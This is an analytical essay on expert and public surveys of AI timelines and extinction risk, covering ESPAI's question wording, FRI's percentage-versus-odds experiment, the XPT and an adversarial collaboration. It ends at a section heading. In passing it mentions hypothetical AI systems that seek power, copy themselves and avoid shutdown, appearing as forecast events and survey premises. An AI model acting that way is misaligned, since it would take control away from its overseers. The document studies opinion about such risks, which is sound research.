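The published paper gives 2116 as the 50% year for full automation, while Adamczewski's table gives 2110. He quotes 2116 in his text but doesn't explain the difference. The most likely cause is his new code, since Grace and colleagues note that minor changes to the code and data cleaning had moved their 2022 HLMI date from 2059 to 2060. The full-automation curve is also so flat that a small difference in probability shifts the date by several years. It rises by about half a percentage point a year between 2051 and 2110, so six years corresponds to roughly three points,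 and probably fewer near the 50% mark.

The merged row changes both the questions and the method of combining answers. To separate the two effects, suppose an analyst had merged the questions with equal weight but kept averaging probabilities. The merged curve would then lie halfway between the two published ones. In 2037 the published probability is 10% for full automation, and interpolating from the table gives about 31% for HLMI. The average is just over 20%, so merging alone would move the 20% year from 2031 to about 2037. The average would be about 36% in 2051 and 65% in 2110. A straight line between those two points reaches 50% in about 2079, but the real curve would probably get there somewhat earlier, because curves like these flatten as they rise.

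So merging accounts for nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073. When Adamczewski ran his settings on each question separately as a check, the 50% years were very similar to the published ones.

Using the median affects both the 20% and 80% years. It moves the 20% year from about 2037 to 2048, and it explains how the merged 80% year can be 2103, earlier than the 80% year for either question. Averaging couldn't produce that result, because the average of two curves can't reach 80% before both of them. The impression that experts expect automation between about 2050 and 2100 therefore depends on using the median, the choice Adamczewski is least confident in.

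### Showing the spread

Adamczewski's most confident recommendation is that the chart should show how much respondents differ, which doesn't change any date. Earlier ESPAI charts showed a few dozen randomly chosen individual curves and a narrow band around the average curve, which marked the statistical uncertainty in the average. A casual reader could mistake that band for the range of opinion. Adamczewski instead shades the middle half of the individual curves, which runs from a 1% to a 60% chance for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. For a short summary, he urges people to quote two points on the curve, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, and not just the year it reaches 50%.

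These figures can also mislead readers about how certain respondents were. *Experts AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a forum post, passed on Adamczewski's results, and a commenter objected that people who are 100% sure of automation by 2103 don't seem like experts. But the survey didn't ask about 2103, and the figures for that year come from the fitted curves. Someone who gave the median HLMI answers of 5, 20 and 50 years never gave a probability above 90%, but a gamma curve fitted to those answers reaches about 98% by 2103. Some respondents did type 100% for earlier years, so the objection has some force, but part of the certainty in the 2103 figures comes from the curve fitting.

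### One date for two questions

Adamczewski's case for merging HLMI and full automation rests partly on his finding that articles citing the survey mostly quote only the HLMI date. All six articles with a single date gave the HLMI one, which would happen about one time in 64 if each choice were a coin toss. The sample is tiny, and there are innocent reasons to choose HLMI, which comes first in the survey paper's abstract and had more than twice as many answers. The survey team has always published both dates, and AI Impacts noted in its blog summary that the two questions "got very different answers". But two of the six articles are economics papers, one of them about real interest rates, and for that subject the date when machines can do every job matters at least as much as the date when they can do every task.

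He also argues that refusing to merge the two questions would be inconsistent, because Grace and colleagues already merge the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. They published the two HLMI curves separately in an appendix, but their headline dates always combine them.

One objection to a merged date is that it averages answers to two different questions. If many respondents read "task" more narrowly than "occupation", 2073 isn't a forecast of either event. The comparison with fixed years and fixed probabilities doesn't fully answer this objection, because both question forms are about the same event by design.

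Even if both questions describe the same event, nothing shows that the truth lies midway between the two answers. Adamczewski chose to weight the questions equally, resampling the 774 full-automation answers so that they would count as much as the 1,714 HLMI answers. Counting every answer once would give HLMI 69% of the weight and produce an earlier date.

A third estimate in the survey gives some reason to lean towards the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If progress continued at the pace each person reported, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, or 2042, which is much closer to 2047 than to 2116. This evidence is weak, because most respondents thought progress had been speeding up, and because nobody knows how many areas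 have to reach human level before machines can do everything.

Readers learn more from "2047 or 2116, depending on the wording" than from the merged date of 2073, and it is hardly longer. The two dates show that a modest change in the question moved the forecast by 69 years, which the merged date hides. Merging does make it harder to quote only the more convenient date, which is a real benefit.

Adamczewski raises a related doubt about his own chart in a footnote. Since answers depend so heavily on wording, he writes, purists might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than divided. He treats this as a philosophical point, but it affects how to read the shaded band. The band pools answers to four versions of the question, so its width comes partly from the wording and partly from differences among respondents.

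Wording doesn't explain all of the variation in answers. Everyone who got the fixed-years HLMI question read the same words, yet the middle 70% of answers for 40 years ahead ranged from 10% to 95%. AI researchers may hold firm and opposing views, or many of them may have no settled view and would give a different number next month. ESPAI can't distinguish these possibilities because each person answered only once. Asking the same people the same question a few weeks apart would help, since firm opinions should stay roughly the same.

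AI Impacts plans to use Adamczewski's code for future editions of the survey. The code, published in his *espai* repository, offers five families of curves, three rules for fitting them and five ways of combining them, so any new date will need to be reported with the method used. If AI Impacts compared a merged median from its next edition with the old headline year of 2047, the forecast would appear to have moved 26 years later even if every respondent had given the same answers as in 2023. Reanalysing the old answers with the new method first would remove this false shift.

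## Extinction questions: wording and answer scale

Rewording a timeline question moved the forecast dates in ESPAI by decades, but when AI Impacts reworded its question about human extinction, the answers changed much less. However, when the Forecasting Research Institute changed the answer scale in a survey of the public, the estimated risk fell by a factor of 750,000.

### Rewording the question for researchers

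In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of its extinction question. Each asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differed only in the cause specified or in whether there was a deadline. Nearly all respondents also answered a broader question, in which they assumed that HLMI will exist and divided 100% among possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Grace and colleagues report these answers.

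| What respondents judged | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same, caused by "future AI advances" within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

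The highest mean among the three versions of the extinction question is about a third higher than the lowest. Wording had a far larger effect on timelines. Asking for probabilities instead of dates doubled the forecast time until a 50% chance of HLMI, and asking about occupations instead of tasks nearly quadrupled it. The extinction medians differ by a factor of two, but because most people answer in round numbers, a small difference in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The 2022 survey produced almost the same figures for the two versions it included, with medians of 5% and 10% and means of 15.7% and 20.5%.

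The effect is small, but the answers are clearly inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of advanced AI is one way that future AI advances could cause extinction, so the loss-of-control version should get an equal or lower probability. It got a higher one in both years. In 2023 the means differed by 3.2 percentage points, and given the sample sizes, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred surveys. Support theory predicts this kind of mistake, because describing a mechanism makes an event easier to imagine.

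The deadline made little difference. Respondents who judged only the next 100 years gave a mean 1.8 points lower than those with no deadline, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Researchers may think nearly all the danger falls in this century, which would fit a pooled HLMI date of 2047, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline. Testing a much shorter deadline, such as ten years, would help distinguish these explanations.

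The broader question gave the lowest mean, 9.0%, although if anything it should have drawn higher numbers than the extinction versions, since it told people to assume HLMI would exist and counted any extremely bad outcome. The most likely explanation is that people had to divide 100% among several outcomes. People doing this tend to give something to each outcome, which leaves less for the extremes. So the largest difference in ESPAI's risk answers probably came from the answer format, although the median stayed at 5%.

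Some researchers object to asking the question at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He argues that questions framed this way promote the idea that AI threatens human existence. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods, Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, points out that half the respondents answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation before being asked about extinction. That doesn't fully answer Dietterich's objection, since everyone still had to put a number on extinction.

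A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and asked them to write down what worried them most about AI. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers the title's question with "our survey suggests not". But a researcher can put extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which she may regard as certain. In ESPAI, 86% of respondents thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The two surveys are compatible, since an open question records which harm comes to mind first rather than the probability someone would give to a particular harm.

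The median was at least 5% on all four questions, and AI Impacts concludes from this that the finding is robust. But all four questions asked for percentages, so their agreement can't show whether the result would hold on a different scale.

### From percentages to odds

FRI tried a different scale on members of the public. Alongside the XPT, it surveyed 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from all causes and 2% from AI.

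FRI then ran a follow-up survey with the same sample. This time the form began with ten examples of events and their odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. The median estimate was 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

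The estimate for extinction from all causes fell from 5% (1 in 20) to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The estimate for extinction from AI fell from 2% (1 in 50) to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. The difference matters for deciding how much to spend on prevention. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to about 270.

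FRI changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show whether the scale, the examples or both caused the drop. A complete test would need four versions, one for each combination of scale and examples, but FRI ran only two.

| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in percentages | 5% | not run |
| Answer as 1 in X | not run | 1 in 15 million |

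The odds version also came second, so some respondents may have changed their answers because they had already thought about the question. That alone is very unlikely to have caused a change this large.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results suggested running something close to the two missing versions. One group would see the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning. The other would see odds, but only for fairly common events, such as a die landing on 5 (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If only the first group gave tiny numbers, that would point to the examples as the cause. If only the second group did, that would point to the scale.

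### Why the odds form gave smaller numbers

One explanation is that asking for a percentage raises people's estimates. Most percentages people see in daily life, such as those in weather forecasts, election polls and exam results, are between 1% and 99%. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely will therefore pick a small number in that range, such as 1%, 2% or 5%. To answer 1 in 15 million, they would have to write 0.0000067%, which few people would do unprompted.

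This can't be the full explanation, because the same people did sometimes write very small percentages. Their median answer on the percentage form for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. The later median on the odds form, for extinction by 2100, was 300 times smaller, although that period includes the years to 2030.

Another explanation is that the examples pull answers down. A respondent who sees the chance of a newborn becoming president given as 1 in 10 million may decide that human extinction is even less likely and write a slightly larger X. The median of 1 in 15 million fits this reasoning. If so, a list that stopped at death by lightning would have produced a median below 1 in 300,000, and the answer would depend mostly on which examples the researchers chose.

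Examples might still improve the answers, since few people have a feel for odds like 1 in 300,000 without them. But the odds answers don't look accurate either. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, which implies about a 1 in 13,000 chance of extinction over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. Natural causes may threaten humans less because we are more numerous and widespread than most mammals. But 1 in 15 million is more than a thousand times lower than the mammal figure, and it is supposed to include the risk from nuclear war and engineered diseases as well.

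The third possibility is that many respondents had no number in mind, only a sense that extinction was possible but extremely unlikely, and chose whichever answer seemed to express that. Another commenter under FRI's announcement noted that a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds low while a 1 in 1,000 chance sounds high, although they are equal. If so, a person who wants to sound unconcerned would choose a much smaller probability when answering in odds than in percentages.

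This last explanation fits the evidence best, since it accounts for both sets of answers without assuming that either reflects a considered estimate. If most people have no real estimate, researchers cannot recover one by correcting the percentage answers for inflation, and averaging the two forms would be meaningless.

### Whether experts would also change their answers

The 912 graduates were not specialists, and it matters much more whether the effect applies to the people whose forecasts reach governments. In a comment on the announcement, an FRI employee writing in a personal capacity said the size of the effect had surprised the team but probably mattered less for the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views about these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

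A critic in the same discussion agreed with the direction of this argument but pointed out that a smaller effect could still be large. The XPT medians for AI-caused extinction by 2100 were 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. The critic imagined the odds form lowering experts' estimates ten-thousandfold and superforecasters' a thousandfold, both far smaller effects than the one on the public. Both medians would then be three or four in a million, and the groups' disagreement would disappear.

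Some evidence supports FRI's side, because the percentage format did not stop many respondents from giving low numbers. Superforecasters' median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was one in a million. For the ESPAI version with a 100-year deadline, Grace and colleagues report that the middle half of AI researchers' answers spanned 19.9 percentage points. Since people mostly answer in round numbers, that almost certainly means a range from 0.1% to 20%, so about a quarter of the researchers wrote 0.1% or less. But this doesn't show what the rest meant by 5%, or what any of them would have written after seeing a list of rare events.

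Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect "might apply at some scale" to their respondents, though they expect quantitative training to reduce it. They note that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, and infer from this that further examples would not lower the answers drastically. This is weak evidence, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to have spent time thinking about it, so the pattern would appear even if thinking had no effect on anyone's estimate. Thinking about AI is also different from comparing its dangers with those of lightning, so the pattern may not show how such comparisons would change the answers.

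AI Impacts found that the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among researchers who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This shows, as AI Impacts argues, that the headline figure doesn't come from worried people being keener to take the survey. But some of these respondents said they could not remember ever thinking about the topic. If they also chose 5%, it may be the number people give when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Grace raises this possibility in the FAQ, asking whether people who answer 5% might really mean something like 0.01%.

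How much this would distort the results depends on whether people quote the median or the mean. Suppose that everyone in ESPAI who answered 5% or less really meant zero. The median would fall from 5% to zero. The mean would change less because it comes mostly from people who gave high numbers. At least 41% of respondents to each extinction version answered 10% or more, so at most 59% answered 5% or less, and changing their answers to zero would lower the mean by no more than three points. For the version about future AI advances, the mean would still be above 13%. It could fall much further if a different answer form also led people who now say 20% to say 1 in 10,000.

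FRI has not publicly settled the question. The employee who replied to the critics said that forecasters had barely studied low probabilities and that an FRI project to study them was underway. Later comments on the announcement run up to the journal publication of the tournament results in 2025, and none mentions repeating the experiment with experts or superforecasters. In November 2025, the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticized FRI's new expert panel and still relied on the experiment with college graduates to show how much presentation can matter. Repeating the experiment with experts or superforecasters would be cheap and would reveal more about the published expert figures than another round of the same percentage questions.

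### A reworded question and a new audience

Other researchers also use ESPAI's question as a benchmark and adapt it for their own samples. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled the audience of a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the talk and argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens to wipe out humanity. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 answered both before and after the talk.

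Before the talk, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% band. AI researchers' median answer to the ESPAI question that Kestin and Soares adapted was 5%. Comparing these medians doesn't show that an informed audience sees ten times as much danger as the experts do.

Kestin and Soares list the reasons for the difference from ESPAI. People who come to an evening talk on the end of humanity are probably more worried than average. They also answered more than two years after ESPAI's respondents, and AI had advanced considerably by then. The wording differed too. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which may have pushed the answers up because it rules out governments stepping in.

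The audience also chose from seven labelled bands instead of typing a number. The 20–40% band was labelled "possible but unlikely", so a person who thought exactly that, and had no number in mind, would have chosen it and been counted as 30% in the analysis. On FRI's odds form, the same person might have written 1 in 30 million. The lowest band, "under 5%", grouped someone who believed the risk was 4% with someone who believed it was one in a billion.

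These results don't show how much each difference contributed. However, Kestin and Soares also used a statement that other pollsters had used word for word, so this part of the survey shows how much the choice of audience can matter on its own. The statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the Harvard audience agreed, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 national poll and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

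The comparison of answers before and after the talk is much sounder, because the same people answered the same question on the same form. Of the 35 who changed their answer about the risk, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it, and the median rose to the 60–80% band. The abstract reports this median as 70%, the midpoint of the band, but respondents could not choose 70% itself. Some of the rise may reflect social pressure to agree with the speaker.

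### Polls that ask about concern

Many polls of the public use verbal answers instead of numbers. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 US adults, 53% of whom said it was "somewhat" or "very" likely that AI would destroy humanity. If "somewhat likely" means better than even, the median American puts the risk above 50%, whereas the median college graduate in FRI's survey put it at 2% on one form and 1 in 30 million on another. The samples and dates differ, and FRI set a deadline of 2100, but a more natural explanation is that "somewhat likely" doesn't correspond to any fixed probability and that many people use it to mean that the danger is real.

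Questions about attitudes give more consistent results, at least in direction. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. A month earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In November 2026 the research group Our World in Data compared five surveys that asked different questions, and in each one more Americans were negative than positive about AI.

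These answers are stable partly because respondents only have to pick a side, for example by saying that AI is moving too fast. With 64% on one side and 8% on the other, a change of wording could shift many answers without reversing the result. The size of the majority does depend on the wording, so pollsters have to repeat the same question to track a trend.

Concern is also harder to interpret than probability, because it combines how likely people think an event is with how bad they think it would be. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to rate how much concern eleven AI-related scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and they say they can't tell whether a high rating means respondents thought a scenario was especially likely, especially disastrous or both. Someone could reasonably be very concerned about extinction whether they put its probability at 0.1% or 50%.

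The same limit applies to polls about policy, including those of experts. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% of respondents preferred slower progress than the current pace, and 38% preferred faster. The questions differed, though opinion may well have changed in three years too. AI Impacts had asked which pace over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future, and stopping was not one of the options. Favouring a slowdown also doesn't show how likely a researcher thinks a disaster is. She may believe that a 1% chance of extinction is reason enough, or she may want more time for reasons unrelated to extinction.

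## Risk estimates under different definitions of disaster

The wording experiments asked about much the same event in each version, so a large gap between the answers meant that they were inconsistent. Most published estimates of AI risk are for different events, so their figures can differ and still be consistent. Such figures are misleading when quoted as rival answers to the same question.

### Catastrophe and extinction in the XPT

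In the XPT, the same people forecast several disasters under written definitions, so their estimates can be compared cleanly. FRI recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, about thirty of whom specialised in AI. They worked in teams and finished forecasting on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

FRI couldn't pay people for being right about 2100, so it used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say, and the closest predictions scored highest.

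Experts' median estimates of the risk from any cause by 2100 were 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction. Superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%. The figures for AI alone come from a summary that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) wrote with the researcher Rose Hadshar.

| Disaster caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
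| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 is 25% of the median probability of an AI catastrophe among AI experts, and 18% among superforecasters. Dividing one median by another is only a rough guide, but the two groups seem to hold similar views on how often an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction. They mostly disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

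The number of deaths a question requires can also change which risk forecasters rank higher. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%).

After the tournament, FRI asked participants for the probability of extinction on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for 2100 was 1%, up from 0.225% in the tournament, and the AI experts' was 6%, up from 2%. But the tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, while the follow-up was about human extinction with no cause specified. The new medians match those that superforecasters and the full expert group had given for extinction from all causes, without assuming AGI. Some or all of the increase may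 therefore come from leaving out the cause.

People with high reciprocal scores gave lower risk estimates. The top fifth of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole, but that fifth was only five people. The superforecasters got better scores because they predicted one another well, and Hadshar suggests that this may be because they are a small community whose members talk to each other a lot. Many of the experts also had a community in common. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which AI risk is a major cause, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

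### Well-known estimates side by side

Other estimates of AI risk differ from the XPT's in the event they forecast, the deadline they set or the condition they assume. The philosopher Toby Ord gave his estimate in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk, and James Fodor gave a far lower one for the same event. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith derived his from a series of premises about AI systems that seek power. The Future Fund, a charitable foundation, offered prizes in 2022 for arguments that would change its estimates.

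| Source | Event | Deadline | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT | At least 10% of humans die within five years | 2100 | None | 12% (AI experts), 2.13% (superforecasters) |
| XPT | Fewer than 5,000 humans left | 2100 | None | 3% (AI experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) |
| Metaculus | Population falls by more than 10% | 2100 | None | 3.99% |
| Metaculus | Population falls by more than 95% | 2100 | None | 1.9% |
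| Ord | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 2120 | None | 10% |
| Fodor | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 2120 | None | 0.0005% |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | None | 5% |
| Carlsmith | Power-seeking AI does over $1 trillion of damage | 2070 | None | 14% |
| Future Fund | Extinction or a drastic loss of potential, through loss of control of AGI | None for the harm | AGI by 2070 | 15% |

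Only a few of these rows match closely enough to compare directly. Ord and Fodor estimated the same event with the same deadline, so differences in definition can't explain why their figures differ by a factor of 20,000. Metaculus's 3.99% is also for nearly the same event as the XPT's catastrophe, and it lies between the two groups' medians.

Ord's 10% estimate and Carlsmith's 5% estimate have deadlines fifty years apart. One person could believe both, so the figures are not evidence that the two men disagree.

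The Future Fund's 15% risk estimate is conditional on AGI arriving. The fund put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100. Hadshar drew a straight line between those points, which gives about 39% by 2070. Multiplying 39% by 15% gives an unconditional risk of 5.8%, close to Carlsmith's estimate.

Some rows in the table look more alike than they are. Hadshar lists Metaculus's 1.9% among the extinction forecasts, but it is for a 95% fall in population, which would leave 400 million of eight billion people alive, 80,000 times the XPT's limit. Hadshar also lists Carlsmith's 14% beside the forecasts of mass death, but it is for more than a trillion dollars of damage, roughly 1% of what the world produces in a year, and nobody has to die for the damage to count. Carlsmith reached it by multiplying four probabilities: that people will be able to build the relevant systems (65%), that they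 will have strong incentives to do so (80%), that safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive (40%), and that some systems will then seek power and do that much damage (65%). Including the remaining steps to existential catastrophe lowers the figure to 5%.

Ord's event and the XPT's catastrophe overlap, but neither contains the other. A permanent takeover by machines that kill nobody would count only as Ord's event, while a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity and left the rest to recover would count only as the XPT's catastrophe. Extinction counts as both. An expert who gives AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100 must therefore give Ord's event at least a 3% chance by 2120, but could put it at 3% or 60% without contradiction.

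The XPT gave participants a briefing on AI extinction that listed seven earlier estimates. Four of them were 5%, although they did not all refer to the same event. Some of the experts may have treated 5% as a sensible starting point.

### The same definition for both sides

FRI's next project gave 22 people who disagreed about AI risk a single definition of disaster. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the evidence that would change their minds.

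Eleven of the 22 participants, nine superforecasters and two experts, were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom FRI expected to give AI more than a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. FRI found many of this second group through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view.

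All the forecasters predicted the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The definition covered extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI that spring, after OpenAI released GPT-4, so the debate was not the main cause of even this small drop.

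FRI chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. It does rule out the possibility that the two sides only seem to disagree because they have different disasters in mind. Rosenberg and colleagues then broadened the definition of the outcome and extended the time horizon.

| Outcome caused by AI | By | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio | Gap in points |
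|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 |
| Over 60% of humans die within five years | 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of a set of bad outcomes | 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any of a set of bad outcomes | 3023 | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

The bad outcomes were extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in average human wellbeing below 4 on a scale of 10. When the definition of a bad outcome is broad enough, most of the disagreement about this century disappears if measured as a ratio, but the disagreement grows if measured in percentage points. Percentage points are the better measure for someone who cares about expected deaths.

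The sceptics' estimates rose mostly because of milder harms. They gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause a large drop in wellbeing by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 2%. The median estimate of the chance that AI would intentionally wipe out humanity by 2100 was 12% for the concerned group and 0.02% for the sceptics.

The concerned group and the sceptics nearly agree on the risk over a thousand years but disagree about when a bad outcome is most likely. The concerned group put the probability at 35% before 2100, 3% in the following century and 1% in the eight centuries after that. The sceptics put it at 7.6%, 12% and 20%. The two groups would therefore give very different advice to a government deciding what to do about AI in the 2020s.

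*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts their premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. FRI's study fixed the definition, and the disagreement that remained was mostly causal. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would beat humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100. But the concerned group's median year for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that society would decide not to use powerful AI widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%. And they doubted that an AI would have any reason to hunt down every human, or could do so easily.

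Forecasters disagree more about probabilities than about priorities. Several sceptics said that even a 1% risk was far too high to accept. In surveys during the XPT, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks.

### The questions each side found most telling

Participants and staff suggested about 250 events that would resolve by 2030 and might change people's minds. FRI turned the best into 33 questions to answer in about ten minutes each, and four to answer in about an hour. For each question, participants estimated the probability of the event and the risk of existential catastrophe if the event happened.

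Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information (VOI), which measures how much the answer should change a person's forecast on average. In their example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. She would raise her forecast to 28% if that happens and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. Learning the answer gives her about 2% of the information she would get from learning whether the catastrophe will happen. The table uses the same measure.

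| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2.04% | under 0.01% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The XPT's superforecasters raise their median for AI extinction to 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
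| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |

Each side would learn most from seeing its own kind of expert change their minds, probably because participants assumed that people whose reasoning they trusted would only do so for a good reason. Some popular topics were useless as tests, since the median participant on each side would not change their forecast at all if US economic growth averaged 4% a year or if the US government required AI systems to be tested before release.

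The question about evaluators was expected to narrow the gap between the two sides the most. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. If evaluators found these abilities, the concerned participant would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic would hardly move, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If they found nothing, the concerned participant would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Both think evaluators will probably find nothing, so they should expect the gap to narrow by about one point, or 5%. The question about alignment researchers would widen the typical gap by about 10%, because only the concerned side would react to the answer.

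These effects are small partly because a person who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to ever raising it above 1%. The questions also resolve seventy years before the event they are meant to help predict. Several surprising events together might change people's estimates much more, but FRI didn't ask about that.

The 5% is also rough, because people's guesses about their future opinions are unstable. FRI asked twice what participants would estimate the risk to be if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median answer was 37%. After about an hour's thought, it was 17%, which was lower than the group's starting forecast. One person in the group answered 90% and another 6%.

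### Unfamiliar arguments

Some people think sceptics give low estimates because they don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives some support to this view. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics and about a tenth were AI safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

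The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and can be switched off if it misbehaves. Others saw future AI as an agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Field also asked how well respondents knew technical terms such as instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated.

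That correlation was weak (−0.23), and causation could run in either direction, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also gave each respondent one of four short readings at random, and their opinions barely changed. The adversarial collaboration is stronger evidence that hearing the arguments isn't enough to persuade sceptics. Its sceptics read a long series of essays arguing for concern, spent 80 hours on the subject and could summarise the other side's reasons accurately, yet their median risk estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points. But they had already stayed sceptical through the XPT, so they may have been the hardest people to persuade.

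Field's survey also shows that answers are hard to interpret when a question leaves the disaster undefined. Of those who answered, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. They may have thought the risks small but worth attention, or had different risks in mind each time. In the free-text answers, one respondent worried about corporations using AI unethically, and another about slow harms such as fake news and growing inequality.

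### Extinction or disempowerment

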